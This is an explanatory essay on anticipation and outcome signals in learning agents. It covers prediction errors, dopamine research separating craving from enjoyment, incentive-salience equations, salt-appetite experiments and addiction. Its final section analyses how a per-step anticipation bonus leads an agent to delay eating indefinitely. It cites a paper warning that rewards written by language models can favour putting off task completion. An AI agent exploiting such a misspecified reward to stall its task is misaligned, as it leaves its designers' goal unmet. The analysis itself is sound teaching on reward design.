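# Anticipation and outcome as separate reward signals in learning agents: craving and enjoyment, fear and pain

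## What a learning agent predicts and what it receives

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents, such as computer programs, robots and animals, that learn from reward. Reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Engineers use the theory to build machines that play games or run equipment, and neuroscientists use it to model how brains learn. The standard theory has one reward signal, and whatever the agent does in expectation of good or bad events derives from that signal. Animals seem to be more complicated, because they react both before an event and when it happens, and the two reactions do not always match.

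A hungry woman smells a stew on the stove, craves it for an hour, then eats it and enjoys it. A boy who burned his hand on the same stove last week is now afraid of the hotplate and keeps his hand well away, although nothing hurts. If he slips and touches it, the burn hurts. Craving and fear come before the outcome, while enjoyment and pain come with it and are called outcome signals.

There are two ways to build an agent that behaves like the woman or the boy. The outcome signal could be the only reward, and the agent could learn everything else from it. Or expecting an outcome could produce its own signal, which the agent also learns from or acts on. Whether an agent needs this extra signal depends on how much it can do with the outcome signal alone, which is a good deal.

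### One reward and a forecast

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is the agent's situation at a given moment, such as standing by the hotplate. An *action* is anything the agent can do in that state, and it may change the state. After each step, the agent receives a *reward*, which is positive for good events, negative for bad ones and zero most of the time. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a meal loses a tenth of its remaining value with each step of delay, so a meal ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

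Psychologists usually use "reward" to mean a thing, such as food, whereas in a reinforcement learning algorithm it is a number. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, ascribes three functions to rewards in the psychologists' sense: they produce learning, they attract the animal and guide its choices, and they give pleasure. The number in the algorithm produces learning directly and guides choices through the forecasts the agent learns, but pleasure does not appear in the algorithm.

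The forecast is the *value estimate*. For a state s, V(s) is the agent's learned forecast of the total discounted reward that will follow: the next reward, plus γ times the one after it, plus γ² times the one after that, and so on. The agent does not have to wait until the end to check it. When it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it computes a *prediction error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

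V(s) is the old forecast, and r + γV(s′) is a slightly better one because it includes a reward the agent has received. The agent then shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ.

Pavlov's dog, which salivates at a bell because a sausage often follows, is a convenient example. Suppose each trial consists of quiet, a bell, a short pause, and then food. Food gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. For easy arithmetic, γ is 1, all values start at 0, and the dog corrects a value by half of each error. The value of the quiet stays at 0 because the bell rings at unpredictable times and more quiet nearly always follows quiet. The value after the food is also 0 because the trial ends there.

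On the first trial, the error is zero at the bell and during the pause. When the food comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from bell to pause gives an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before the food comes, and the value of the bell rises to 0.25. On the third trial, the bell produces an error when it sounds.

| Trial | Error as the bell starts | Error as the pause starts | Error as the food arrives | Value of the bell afterwards |
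|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.69 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The errors in every row add up to 1, the size of the meal, so learning moves the error to an earlier moment without increasing the total. If the food doesn't come after the agent has learned to expect it, the error at the usual mealtime is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If a burn replaces the food throughout, every sign reverses and the bell ends up with a value of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the error at the bell for food would settle at 0.81 instead of 1 because the food comes later.

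The trained dog still receives a reward of 0 at the bell, but it has a large prediction error there. A prediction error trains behaviour much as a reward does, so a dog that could ring the bell by pressing a lever would learn to press it. A single reward and a prediction are enough to produce this effect, though an observer might easily conclude that the bell had become a reward in its own right.

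Brains appear to contain something close to this error. In Schultz's laboratory, monkeys got drops of apple juice after a light came on. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, fired at the juice early in training and at the light later, and they fell below their resting rate when the juice did not come. A chapter in *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward* (edited by Gottfried, 2011) adds evidence from brain scans of people who learned that certain patterns preceded a sweet taste. The simple model does not match the neurons when a reward comes early. It yields a negative error at the time the reward was due, but Hollerman and Schultz found in 1998 that the neurons' firing does not dip then.

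### Critic and actor

Many designs have two learning parts, because an agent that knows the value of a state still needs a way to choose an action there. The *critic* learns the value estimates. The *actor* learns a probability for every action in each state and picks actions according to those probabilities. The same prediction error trains both. Suppose the dog wanders from the hall, with a value of 0.3, into the kitchen, with a value of 0.8, and hasn't found any food yet. With γ still at 1, the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Even without food, the critic raises its estimate for the hall, and the actor makes the walk to the kitchen more likely next time.

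In a 2004 experiment described in *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward*, O'Doherty and colleagues looked for the critic and the actor in the brains of hungry volunteers. In one task, the volunteers chose between two actions that led to juice with different probabilities. In the other, they received the same cues and juice but made no choices. The striatum receives much of the brain's dopamine. Activity in its lower part followed prediction errors in both tasks, as a critic's should, while activity in its upper part followed them only when people chose. Schonberg and colleagues later used a task that about half of their participants failed to learn, and the error signal in the upper striatum was weaker in those who failed. They may have failed because the actor lacked its training signal, but the scans can't rule out that the signal was weak because they weren't learning.

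### A division of behaviour is not a division of signals

The distinction between anticipation and outcome resembles an older one in the study of animal behaviour, between *appetitive* and *consummatory* behaviour. The older distinction goes back to a 1918 article by Wallace Craig, which Burghardt and Burkhardt, in *Wallace Craig's Appetites and Aversions as Constituents of Instincts*, count among the seminal works of the field. Appetitive behaviour is the searching and approaching that brings an animal to its goal. Consummatory behaviour is what the animal does once it gets there, such as biting, chewing and swallowing. *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (Cheon, Park and colleagues, 2025) traces the distinction to a dispute over whether behaviour is learned or innate. Appetitive acts vary and improve with trial and error, whereas consummatory acts are mostly innate and look much alike across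 a species. For example, a mother rat may climb over a barrier or walk round it to reach a pup outside the nest, but she has no such range of ways to swallow.

The distinction between the two phases concerns how the body produces movements, so it isn't evidence of two reward signals. Through reinforcement learning, an animal finds whatever route gets it to the food. Swallowing is a motor program that the brainstem runs more or less ready-made, and nobody learns from reward which muscles to tighten, or in what order, to vomit. An agent with one reward for food and a built-in swallowing reflex would show both phases. The phases also don't map cleanly onto learned and innate mechanisms. An act may look rigid only because there is one best way to do it and every animal learns that way early, and an animal may learn when to start an act whose details are innate.

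If a drug changes how an animal approaches a reward but not how it behaves on reaching it, the animal may still have only one reward signal. In *Medial Preoptic Regulation of the Ventral Tegmental Area*, Iyilikci, Balthazart and Ball (2017) used a drug to silence two brain regions in male Japanese quail. One region promotes male sexual behaviour, and the other is a major source of dopamine. When they silenced one region on the left and the other on the right, so that the two could not work together on either side, the males were slower to approach a female. Once they could reach her, the drug had no clear effect on mating. Only eight birds had the drug tubes in the right places, but even a much larger experiment with the same result would fit two explanations. The bird may have separate reward signals for approach and mating, or it may have a single reward signal that it needs for approach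 and an innate mating routine that runs without that signal.

Researchers use seeking behaviour, such as lever pressing, as a stand-in for craving because they can't measure craving directly in animals. *Procedural separation of appetitive and consummatory behaviors in operant ethanol self‐administration*, a review of animal research on drinking, treats changes in alcohol-seeking as a possible model of changes in craving. This is a reasonable proxy, but an animal might also seek less because it has forgotten where the alcohol is.

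### Reward and utility

Economists and decision theorists speak of utility more often than of reward, but the two differ. A reward is a number that an agent receives when something happens. A *utility function* is a rule that scores states of the world, including states that the agent only predicts. Such an agent uses a model of the world to predict the result of each action, scores the results and takes the action with the best score. It could avoid a hotplate it had never touched if its model included burns and its utility function scored them low. The score can also depend on things the agent will never receive a signal about, such as whether its young eat well after it dies.

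The closest equivalent in neuroscience is what *Neurobiology of Sensation and Reward* describes as a forward model, in which the animal works through the states that an action would bring and the rewards available in them, instead of looking up a stored value. A forward model still adds up rewards, so it is not a utility function in the full sense, but it also computes from predicted states. Overfeeding can show which method an agent uses. After filling up on one food, an agent with stored values keeps working for that food until it has eaten some and found it disappointing, while an agent with a forward model stops at once. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty ran this test on people in 2009, after teaching them two responses that earned two different foods. Those who had trained for two short sessions quickly cut back on the response for the food they were full of, while those who had trained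 for twelve sessions over three days tended to carry on. The same person can apparently act on either new predictions or old ones, depending on practice.

Utility has itself split into several notions. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguished the following:

- Experienced utility is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome is as the person lives through it.
- Predicted utility is the person's belief about how pleasant or unpleasant it will be.
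- Remembered utility is the person's judgement of it afterwards.
- Decision utility is the weight that the outcome carries in a choice, which an observer infers from the choice.

Their opening example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock and uses that toaster as readily as the other. The toasters differ greatly in experienced utility but have the same decision utility for him. In reinforcement learning terms, he has an outcome signal but no forecast, so the pain protects him only while it lasts.

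People with sound memories also forecast badly, and they do so systematically. Kahneman and colleagues report that patients' overall ratings of a colonoscopy had a correlation of 0.67 with the average of the worst moment and the last moments, but only 0.03 with how long the procedure took. In a trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many it was milder than what came before, and those patients remembered the whole procedure as less bad. An added minute of discomfort could only lower a value estimate that adds up reward step by step. Rats' fear after repeated shocks likewise depends on how strong the shocks were and not on how long they lasted. So animals carry forward a forecast of some sort from an outcome, but it is not quite the sum that the theory prescribes.

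Berridge and Aldridge (2008), in *Decision Utility, the Brain, and Pursuit of Hedonic Goals*, apply the same scheme to two terms of their own. "Wanting" is the pull that a cue or a vividly imagined reward exerts on behaviour, which they class as a form of decision utility. "Liking" is the pleasure of the outcome, which is experienced utility. Craving and enjoyment are plain names for the two. "Wanting" and "liking" can diverge, which Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, calls a problem for accounts of how animals choose. "Wanting" a thing also differs from expecting to like it. Berridge and Aldridge call a choice rational if people pursue a thing to the degree that they expect to like it, even if they turn out to be wrong, and irrational if they "want" it more than they expect to like it.

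### Four roles

"Anticipation" may therefore refer to a forecast, an urge, or a feeling during the wait. The outcome signal adds a fourth role, and each of the four has a good and a bad version.

| Role | Good outcome: the stew | Bad outcome: the burn |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A positive value estimate: the smell means food soon | A negative value estimate: touching the hotplate means a burn |
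| Pull | Craving, which draws the woman to the stove | The push of fear, which keeps the boy's hand away |
| Feeling while waiting | Looking forward | Dread |
| Outcome signal | Enjoyment | Pain |

The columns do not correspond exactly. Learning researchers use "fear" for both the expectation of harm and the power of that expectation to drive avoidance, so fear fills two cells, whereas craving fills one. A person can also have a forecast without any of the rest. Most people know roughly when their next dental check-up is due, and on most days this knowledge neither prompts them to act nor troubles them.

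The feeling while waiting for an outcome is the role most often overlooked. Kahneman's list has no separate place for it, so the pleasure of looking forward to a holiday would presumably count as experienced utility of the weeks before. *Measuring happiness under interpersonal comparison* does list "anticipation utility" alongside decision and experienced utility. Psychologists who study motivation also use the term "anticipatory pleasure", but *Trait Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Effort Expenditure for Reward* bases the idea largely on research into "wanting", which is a pull toward a reward rather than a feeling while waiting for it.

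"Savouring" is the most confusing term because it has two meanings. In everyday speech, a man savours a wine when he drinks it slowly and attends to the taste, which is enjoyment of an outcome. In economics, he savours it when he takes pleasure in looking forward to drinking it. Economists call the pleasure or displeasure of waiting *anticipatory utility*, and it matters to them because it can change when people want something to happen. The plain words "enjoy" and "look forward to" keep the two meanings separate.

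## Craving without enjoyment, and enjoyment without craving

People usually crave the things they enjoy, but craving is not just the expectation of enjoyment. For a long time, the leading theory of dopamine, proposed by the neuroscientist Roy Wise, was that it produces both the pleasure of food, sex and drugs and the pleasure of the cues that come before them. On this theory, an animal without working dopamine would lose interest in food because food no longer pleased it. Wise later withdrew the claim that blocking dopamine reduces pleasure, but it had already spread to the newspapers, and the Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* still lists it as a common myth.

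Berridge and Robinson (1998) argued in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that reward consists of several processes, including enjoyment, craving, and learning what predicts what. These processes normally occur together, but experimenters can separate them. Berridge and Robinson concluded that animals need dopamine to crave things, but not to enjoy them or to learn new likes and dislikes.

### Enjoyment in a rat's face

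To test this, an experimenter needs a measure of enjoyment that craving does not affect. The amount a rat eats is no use, because a rat might eat more from stronger craving or greater enjoyment. Berridge and Robinson instead looked at how rats react to a taste already in the mouth. Rats lick their lips and stick out their tongues at sugar, and they gape at bitter quinine. Human babies react similarly. The experimenter can squirt the liquid straight into the rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach, choose or work for anything.

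These reactions might be reflexes. Babies born with almost no cortex make the same faces, so the faces can't prove that anyone consciously feels pleasure. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks partly for this reason. The reactions do at least show how good or bad a taste is for that animal at that moment, because the same taste can produce different reactions. A rat that became ill after a sweet taste will gape at that taste later, and a rat that is short of salt responds with signs of pleasure to brine that it would normally find disgusting.

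### Rats without dopamine

A poison called 6-hydroxydopamine kills the neurons that release dopamine. After a large enough dose in the brain, a rat can still walk, chew and swallow, but it ignores food and water and will starve unless someone feeds it artificially.

Berridge and Robinson used the poison to remove up to 99% of the dopamine from the nucleus accumbens and the neostriatum, the two main parts of the striatum. They then studied the rats' facial reactions to tastes in three experiments. In the first, the rats reacted normally to sugar and to quinine. In the second, the rats learned a taste aversion, and their reaction to the taste changed as it does in healthy rats. In the third, the rats received diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to rats without acting through dopamine, and their signs of enjoyment increased by the normal amount. These rats still enjoyed sugar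 but made no effort to get it.

The second experiment is weaker evidence about learning than about enjoyment. It shows that a rat with almost no dopamine can learn to dislike a taste, but not that it can learn which lever to press. The prediction error in dopamine neurons seems best suited to that second kind of learning. Dopamine could both carry the error that trains actions and make cues attractive.

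Changing dopamine in other ways also affects effort but not enjoyment. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes rats that run more eagerly to sweet food and work harder for it when their dopamine rises. It also describes animals with too many of one type of dopamine receptor, which work less for a reward but show normal signs of enjoying it. In an early experiment, Berridge and Valenstein stimulated rats' dopamine systems with electrodes. The rats' drive to eat rose about fourfold, but their faces showed no extra pleasure.

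Drugs such as amphetamine raise dopamine and can make people euphoric, which Berridge and Robinson discuss as a possible problem for their theory. But they also reviewed studies in which people rated their own pleasure after taking dopamine-blocking drugs, and concluded that conscious pleasure persists.

### Two drugs and three signals

Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry*, tried to separate enjoyment, craving and prediction in a single experiment. They taught rats that one sound was followed by a second sound and then by sugar. The first sound is the most informative, because a rat that has heard it can predict both the second sound and the sugar. The second sound comes just before the sugar, when the rat craves it most. Enjoyment is greatest when the sugar is in the rat's mouth.

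On different days, the researchers injected either DAMGO, which acts like an opioid, or amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into a small area of the nucleus accumbens where opioids increase pleasure. They recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, the main region the nucleus accumbens sends its output to. During the test they played the sounds and gave the sugar separately, so the rats could not learn anything new about what the sounds meant while drugged.

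| Measure | Opioid drug | Dopamine drug |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at the first sound (prediction) | No change | No change |
| Firing at the second sound (craving) | Increase | Increase |
| Firing at the sugar (enjoyment) | Increase | No change |
| Facial signs of enjoyment | Increase | No change |
| Chocolate sweets eaten in half an hour | From about 7 to about 10 | From about 7 to about 10 |

The dopamine drug made the rats crave more without enjoying more. The extra firing at the second sound came in a burst that faded within about 0.3 seconds, while the extra firing at the sugar built up slowly and lasted longer. With the opioid, some neurons fired more at the sound only, some at the sugar only, and some at both.

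The evidence for craving without enjoyment is cleaner than the evidence for enjoyment without craving, because the opioid raised both. Peciña and Berridge, in *Dopamine or opioid stimulation of nucleus accumbens similarly amplify cue-triggered ‘wanting’*, likewise found that either kind of drug increased the craving that a cue triggered. The better evidence for enjoyment without craving therefore comes from the rats that lost their dopamine. The design also depends on the assumption that craving peaks at the second sound and prediction at the first. Rats poke their noses into the sugar dish much more often during the second sound, which supports this assumption.

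Individuals that have learned the same prediction can also differ in craving. When a lever slides out of the wall just before food arrives, some rats go to the lever and handle it, while others go straight to where the food will appear. Both kinds of rat have learned that food follows the lever, but only the first kind finds the lever itself attractive. *Dynamic Encoding of Incentive Salience in the Ventral Pallidum* reports recordings from both kinds, with the strongest responses in the rats that were drawn to the lever.

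The distinction between wanting and liking is less clear in human brain scans. In *Frontostriatal pathways gate processing of behaviorally relevant reward dimensions*, activity in the lower striatum rose with people's ratings of both how much they wanted things and how much they liked them, while activity in the pallidum rose only with ratings of liking. In rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum respond to both wanting and liking. But a rating of wanting measures how much people believe they want something, which may differ from how strongly a cue attracts them.

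### A factor for the state of the body

Hunger makes the smell of a stew more tempting even before the first spoonful. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces the theory behind this to the psychologists Dalbir Bindra and Frederick Toates. In the 1970s, Bindra proposed that a cue takes on some of the attraction of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Toates added that the strength of this attraction depends on the state of the animal's body when it meets the cue.

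Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned this idea into an equation. "Incentive salience" is the technical name for craving. In the simplest version of the model, the pull of a cue is

κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward that comes with or right after the cue, and γV(s′) is the discounted value estimate of what follows. The new term, κ (kappa), is a positive number that represents the body's state. If the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ is 1 and the pull equals the ordinary value estimate. Hunger raises κ above 1 for food cues, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so thirst makes water cues more attractive but normally doesn't change the pull of food cues.

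κ multiplies only the immediate reward. Suppose that sugar is worth 1 and γ is 0.9. In the experiment with two sounds, no reward comes straight after the first sound, so its pull is κ × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whatever the value of κ. The second sound comes just before the sugar, so its pull is κ × 1. With κ at 1, the two sounds are nearly equal, at 0.9 and 1. If a drug doubles κ, the first stays at 0.9 and the second rises to 2.

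Zhang and colleagues compared this with recordings from rats that had learned the same kind of sequence. Some of the rats then received repeated large doses of amphetamine, which make the dopamine system more sensitive for a long time, and waited a month before the test. In untreated rats, neurons in the ventral pallidum responded most to the first sound. Either the earlier doses or a fresh dose shifted the response towards the second sound, and the two together shifted it further. The change appeared the first time the rats heard the second sound in the new state, before they could have learned anything new about it.

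In trained rats, amphetamine increased the response to the second sound. A supporter of the single-reward theory might explain this by saying that the drug simply amplifies the prediction error, which dopamine neurons are thought to carry. But in a trained rat, the prediction error is largest at the first sound, so amplifying it should have increased the response there the most.

The equation also affects choices between immediate and later rewards. Suppose an animal can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 1.5 one step later. With κ at 1, it chooses the later reward, because 0.9 × 1.5 is 1.35. With κ at 2, the immediate reward counts for 2, so it chooses that one. Economists use an equation of the same form, called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, to describe people who give extra weight to immediate rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the extra weight changes with appetite, so the same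 person could choose the immediate reward before lunch and wait for the larger one after it.

κ changes how strongly a cue attracts the animal but leaves the stored value estimates as they were. Craving in this model is therefore not a second reward from which the agent learns. It is an adjustment that the agent makes to a learned value when a cue appears. Other designs are possible: a model of the basal ganglia, the group of brain structures that includes the striatum, lets the body's state affect learning too, in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*.

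### The salt experiment

Hunger is a poor test of the theory because every animal has been hungry and may have learned how good food is in that state. A need for salt is a better test because laboratory food contains plenty of salt, so a laboratory rat has almost certainly never run short of it.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, trained rats with two levers, each with its own sound. When one lever came through the wall, the rat got a squirt of sugar water, and when the other came out on the opposite side, it got a squirt of disgustingly salty water. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to keep away from the salt lever. On a later day, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the hormones of salt deficiency. The rats then approached the salt lever almost as eagerly as the sugar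 lever, although they had not tasted the salt again. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change.

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory found a matching change in the brain. Rats heard one tone before a solution three times as salty as seawater, another before sugar, and a third before nothing. At first, only the sugar tone made neurons in the ventral pallidum fire strongly. After an overnight treatment that depleted the rats' sodium, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. The responses to the other two tones stayed the same, so the treatment had not simply made the rats more excitable.

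Rats in this state will even drink something they would normally avoid. Several laboratories gave rats salt mixed with a bitter or sour flavour and later made them short of salt. The rats then drank the bitter or sour liquid with no salt in it.

The simple version of Zhang and colleagues' equation cannot produce these results. Suppose that the sugar lever has a value of 1.3 and the salt lever −1.3, which are the values that the researchers used in their simulations. Multiplying −1.3 by a κ of 5 gives −6.5, so a rat that needed salt would run from the salt lever faster than before. For cases in which something bad becomes good, the researchers therefore add the logarithm of κ instead:

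r + log κ

The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, so the salt lever's value rises from −1.3 to about 0.3, which makes the lever mildly attractive. It would be as attractive as the sugar lever if κ were about 13.

### Adding or multiplying

A negative κ could also turn a bad taste into a good one, but it would reverse the order of preference. If three salt solutions have values of −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the worst one the best, while adding 4 gives 3, 2 and 1 and keeps them in order. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) points out that rats keep the order, since even when short of salt they prefer a moderately salty solution to a very salty one.

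Still, a theory that multiplies in some cases and adds in others looks patched to fit the data. The additive rule is also odd because it gives a slightly salty drink the same boost as a very salty one. Smith and Read propose that the rat evaluates several features of the drink separately, multiplies each by the corresponding need, and adds the results. For example, salty water supplies sodium, which is good for a rat that lacks it, but very salty water also risks leaving too much salt in the blood.

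In their example, the moderate solution has 0.5 units of sodium and no danger, and the strong solution has 1 unit of each. The need to avoid danger stays at 2. If the need for sodium is 1, the strong solution is worth 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1.

| Need for sodium | Moderate solution | Strong solution |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (too much salt already) | −0.5 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 |

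At a need of 3, both solutions are attractive and the moderate one is still better, as in the rats. One rule covers every case, using only multiplication and addition. Smith and Read add that the brain seems to have partly separate systems for approach and avoidance, which would produce the same pattern if one handled the sodium and the other the danger.

This explanation requires a larger set of needs and features, whose sizes the modeller can choose to fit the result. But the two theories make different predictions. With these numbers, the strong solution overtakes the moderate one once the need for sodium exceeds 4, as the last row shows. Under the additive rule, the order never changes, however badly the rat needs salt. An experiment with severely depleted rats could help decide between the theories.

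### Is craving a forecast after all?

McClure, Daw and Montague proposed in 2003 that craving is the learned value estimate. On their account, an animal uses dopamine to learn which situations lead to reward, dopamine also biases the animal towards those situations, and Berridge and Robinson's "wanting" is another name for this bias. The proposal is simple because it adds no new quantity to the standard theory. It also explains gradual changes in craving, since each new experience of a reward raises or lowers the stored value a little.

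The salt experiment is strong evidence against the view that craving is only a stored value learned from prediction errors. On that view, the rat's stored value for the salt lever was negative and could change only through a new prediction error, which required tasting the salt again. The rat should have backed away when it first saw the lever in a salt-depleted state, but it approached.

However, a rat with a forward model could make a forecast without relying on stored values. It could remember that the lever means salt, work out that salt would now be good, and go to the lever. Dayan and Berridge took up this possibility in 2014. In Smith and Read's summary, they argue that the response to a cue can draw on a model of what the cue predicts, but that nobody has yet worked out an adequate mathematical account of how this works. Smith and Read describe the process as imaginary retasting,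 in which the cue brings back the taste and the rat evaluates it again.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a sufficiently flexible forward model could reproduce the result, but give reasons to think that craving works differently from planning. One comes from an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and later acquired an aversion to the sugar water. The rats kept seeking it until they tasted it again and found they disliked it. So the system that plans actions seems to need a new taste of the reward, while attraction to the salt lever changed without one.

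Craving also comes and goes with the cue. In another type of experiment, rats that have learned to press a lever for sugar press it in bursts when they hear a sound that used to come before sugar. Amphetamine in the nucleus accumbens makes the bursts larger, but only during the sound, which lasts about 30 seconds. Between sounds, the rats press no more than usual even though the drug is still active. If the drug worked by raising the value of sugar in the rats' planning, they should press more between sounds too. Planning also doesn't easily explain why rats nibble a lever, which they can't eat.

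None of this rules out a forward model that runs only when a cue is present. Such a model would still need an innate process to evaluate the remembered taste according to the body's needs, because the rats had never been short of salt and could not have learned that salt is good in that state. The salt experiment therefore separates craving from stored values much more convincingly than from forecasts in general. It also provides little evidence that craving and enjoyment are separate, because a lack of salt increases both, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The dopamine experiments are better evidence for that separation.

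### Addiction

Addiction is the main human case of craving without enjoyment. According to Robinson and Berridge's theory of *incentive sensitisation*, repeated use of drugs such as cocaine or heroin makes the brain's dopamine system more sensitive, and the change can last for years. The drug and its cues then trigger stronger cravings, but the drug gives no more pleasure than before and may give less. In the model, κ for the drug stays high while the person's forecast of enjoyment stays the same or falls. A woman who gave up cocaine long ago might pass a street where she used to buy it and feel a powerful urge to use it again, even though she expects little pleasure and is no longer in withdrawal.

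The theory can also explain why an addict mostly craves one thing, since each appetite has its own κ. The separation isn't perfect, and some people addicted to cocaine also develop unusually strong sexual urges. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* applies the distinction between craving and enjoyment to gambling, where there is no drug to sensitise the brain directly.

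A single-reward theory can also explain how someone could crave a drug without enjoying it. If the drug raises dopamine directly, and dopamine carries the prediction error, then every dose registers in the brain as better than expected. The value estimate for the drug would keep growing however little the person enjoyed it. This might well happen in some addicts. But it can't explain why the sensitised rats craved sugar more strongly after their amphetamine binges, because the amphetamine had never come after the cue for sugar.

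Relief is harder to rule out as an explanation. Addicts may take a drug to end the misery of withdrawal, and that relief would be an ordinary outcome signal. Proponents of incentive sensitisation point out that people relapse long after withdrawal has ended. But the urge itself can be unpleasant, and someone who expects no pleasure from the drug may still expect to feel better once taking it ends the urge.

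In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that the addict's distress comes from the frustration of a goal the addict already has, so the distress cannot have created that goal. He also thinks the word "wanting" is misleading. When someone longs for a drink on a hot day, the thought of the drink seems good, and Carruthers counts this felt desire as closer to "liking". But Berridge's "wanting" can occur when nothing about the object seems good. Carruthers gives the example of taking a break from writing and repeatedly starting another game of solitaire, although he is bored and would be quite happy to go back to work.

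Carruthers concludes that "wanting" is a goal or an intention, which the brain's reward system can set up directly without any expectation of pleasure. He doesn't think such states are habits, because a habit is a fixed routine that is usually easy to interrupt once a person notices it. An addict who can't inject a drug will readily snort it, and becomes upset if there is no way to get it at all. He also doesn't think "wanting" is like the urge to run from a bear, because addicts can make long and elaborate plans.

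He also cites old experiments in which people could press a button to stimulate areas near their striatum. They pressed it almost continually, sometimes doing nothing else, but showed little sign of enjoyment and mostly described an urge to press again. These results fit his view and Berridge's equally well.

Carruthers's account fits an addict's planning better than Zhang and colleagues' model does. A goal can last all day, while the pull in the rat experiments faded within seconds of the cue. An addict who spends an afternoon raising money for a dose must have a motive that persists without a cue. Berridge's definition may allow for this, because a vividly imagined reward can also trigger craving, and the addict might keep imagining the drug. The experiments with tones and levers do not test whether imagination can sustain craving in this way.

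## When adding anticipation to reward changes what an agent does

In Zhang and colleagues' model, craving is not a reward, but a designer could build an agent that receives extra reward whenever it expects something good, and learns from that reward. Adding this reward to make the agent keener to eat can instead make it starve with food in front of it.

The agent's value estimates already draw it towards a meal. If it also receives reward for expecting the meal, its total reward double-counts the meal, once as food and once as expectation. The reward for expecting the meal also stops as soon as the agent eats.

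### A meal that can wait

Suppose a meal gives a reward of 10 and never spoils. At each step the agent can eat it, which ends the task, or wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, eating now is worth 10 and eating one step later is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should eat at once.

Now add a bonus b for each step that the agent spends waiting. Waiting one step and then eating is worth b + 9, which is more than 10 if b is greater than 1. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, and at every step after that, so it never eats. In general, waiting n steps and then eating is worth

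10b + 0.9ⁿ × (10 − 10b)

If b is below 1, the second term is positive and shrinks with every step of delay, so eating immediately is best. If b is above 1, the second term is negative, so the total keeps growing towards 10b as the agent waits.

A small anticipation bonus can stop the agent eating, because it only has to exceed the value the meal loses when delayed by one step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a meal worth 10 loses 0.1 in one step, so any bonus above 0.1 is enough. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards that language models write for other agents, similarly warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour putting off the end of a task.

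Whether the agent is making a mistake depends on what the bonus represents. If the designer added it to help the agent get fed, the bonus has failed. If waiting is itself valuable, as it may be for people who choose to postpone a treat, the bonus measures value that the food reward leaves out.

### A bonus that grows with the forecast

An agent might reasonably look forward more to a better meal. To model this, let the bonus be a fraction η (eta) of the discounted value estimate of the next state. The value of an action is then

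r + ηγV(s′) + γV(s′) = r + γ(1 + η)V(s′)

This is the ordinary formula with a discount factor of γ(1 + η) instead of γ, so the bonus makes the agent more patient. With γ at 0.9 and η at 0.1, the new factor is 0.99. Offered a meal worth 10 now or one worth 12 two steps later, the agent without the bonus values the later meal at 0.81 × 12 ≈ 9.7 and eats now. With the bonus, it values the later meal at about 11.8 and waits.

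With η at 0.2, the new factor is 1.08, so delay makes a meal more valuable. The agent's estimate for the uneaten meal rises from 10 to 10.8, then to 11.7, and passes 100 after 30 updates. The estimate keeps growing, so the agent never eats. The agent's behavior changes when γ(1 + η) reaches 1, which here happens at η = 1/9. At this value of η, the bonus for expecting a meal of 10 is 1, the same threshold as before.

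The estimate keeps growing because the agent learns from the bonus and then calculates the next bonus from what it has learned. A separate forecast that counted only food would prevent this, but it would not make the agent behave sensibly. If the agent kept waiting instead of eating, an accurate forecast of food would fall to zero, and so would the bonus. The agent would then eat again, the forecast would recover, and the agent would go back to waiting.

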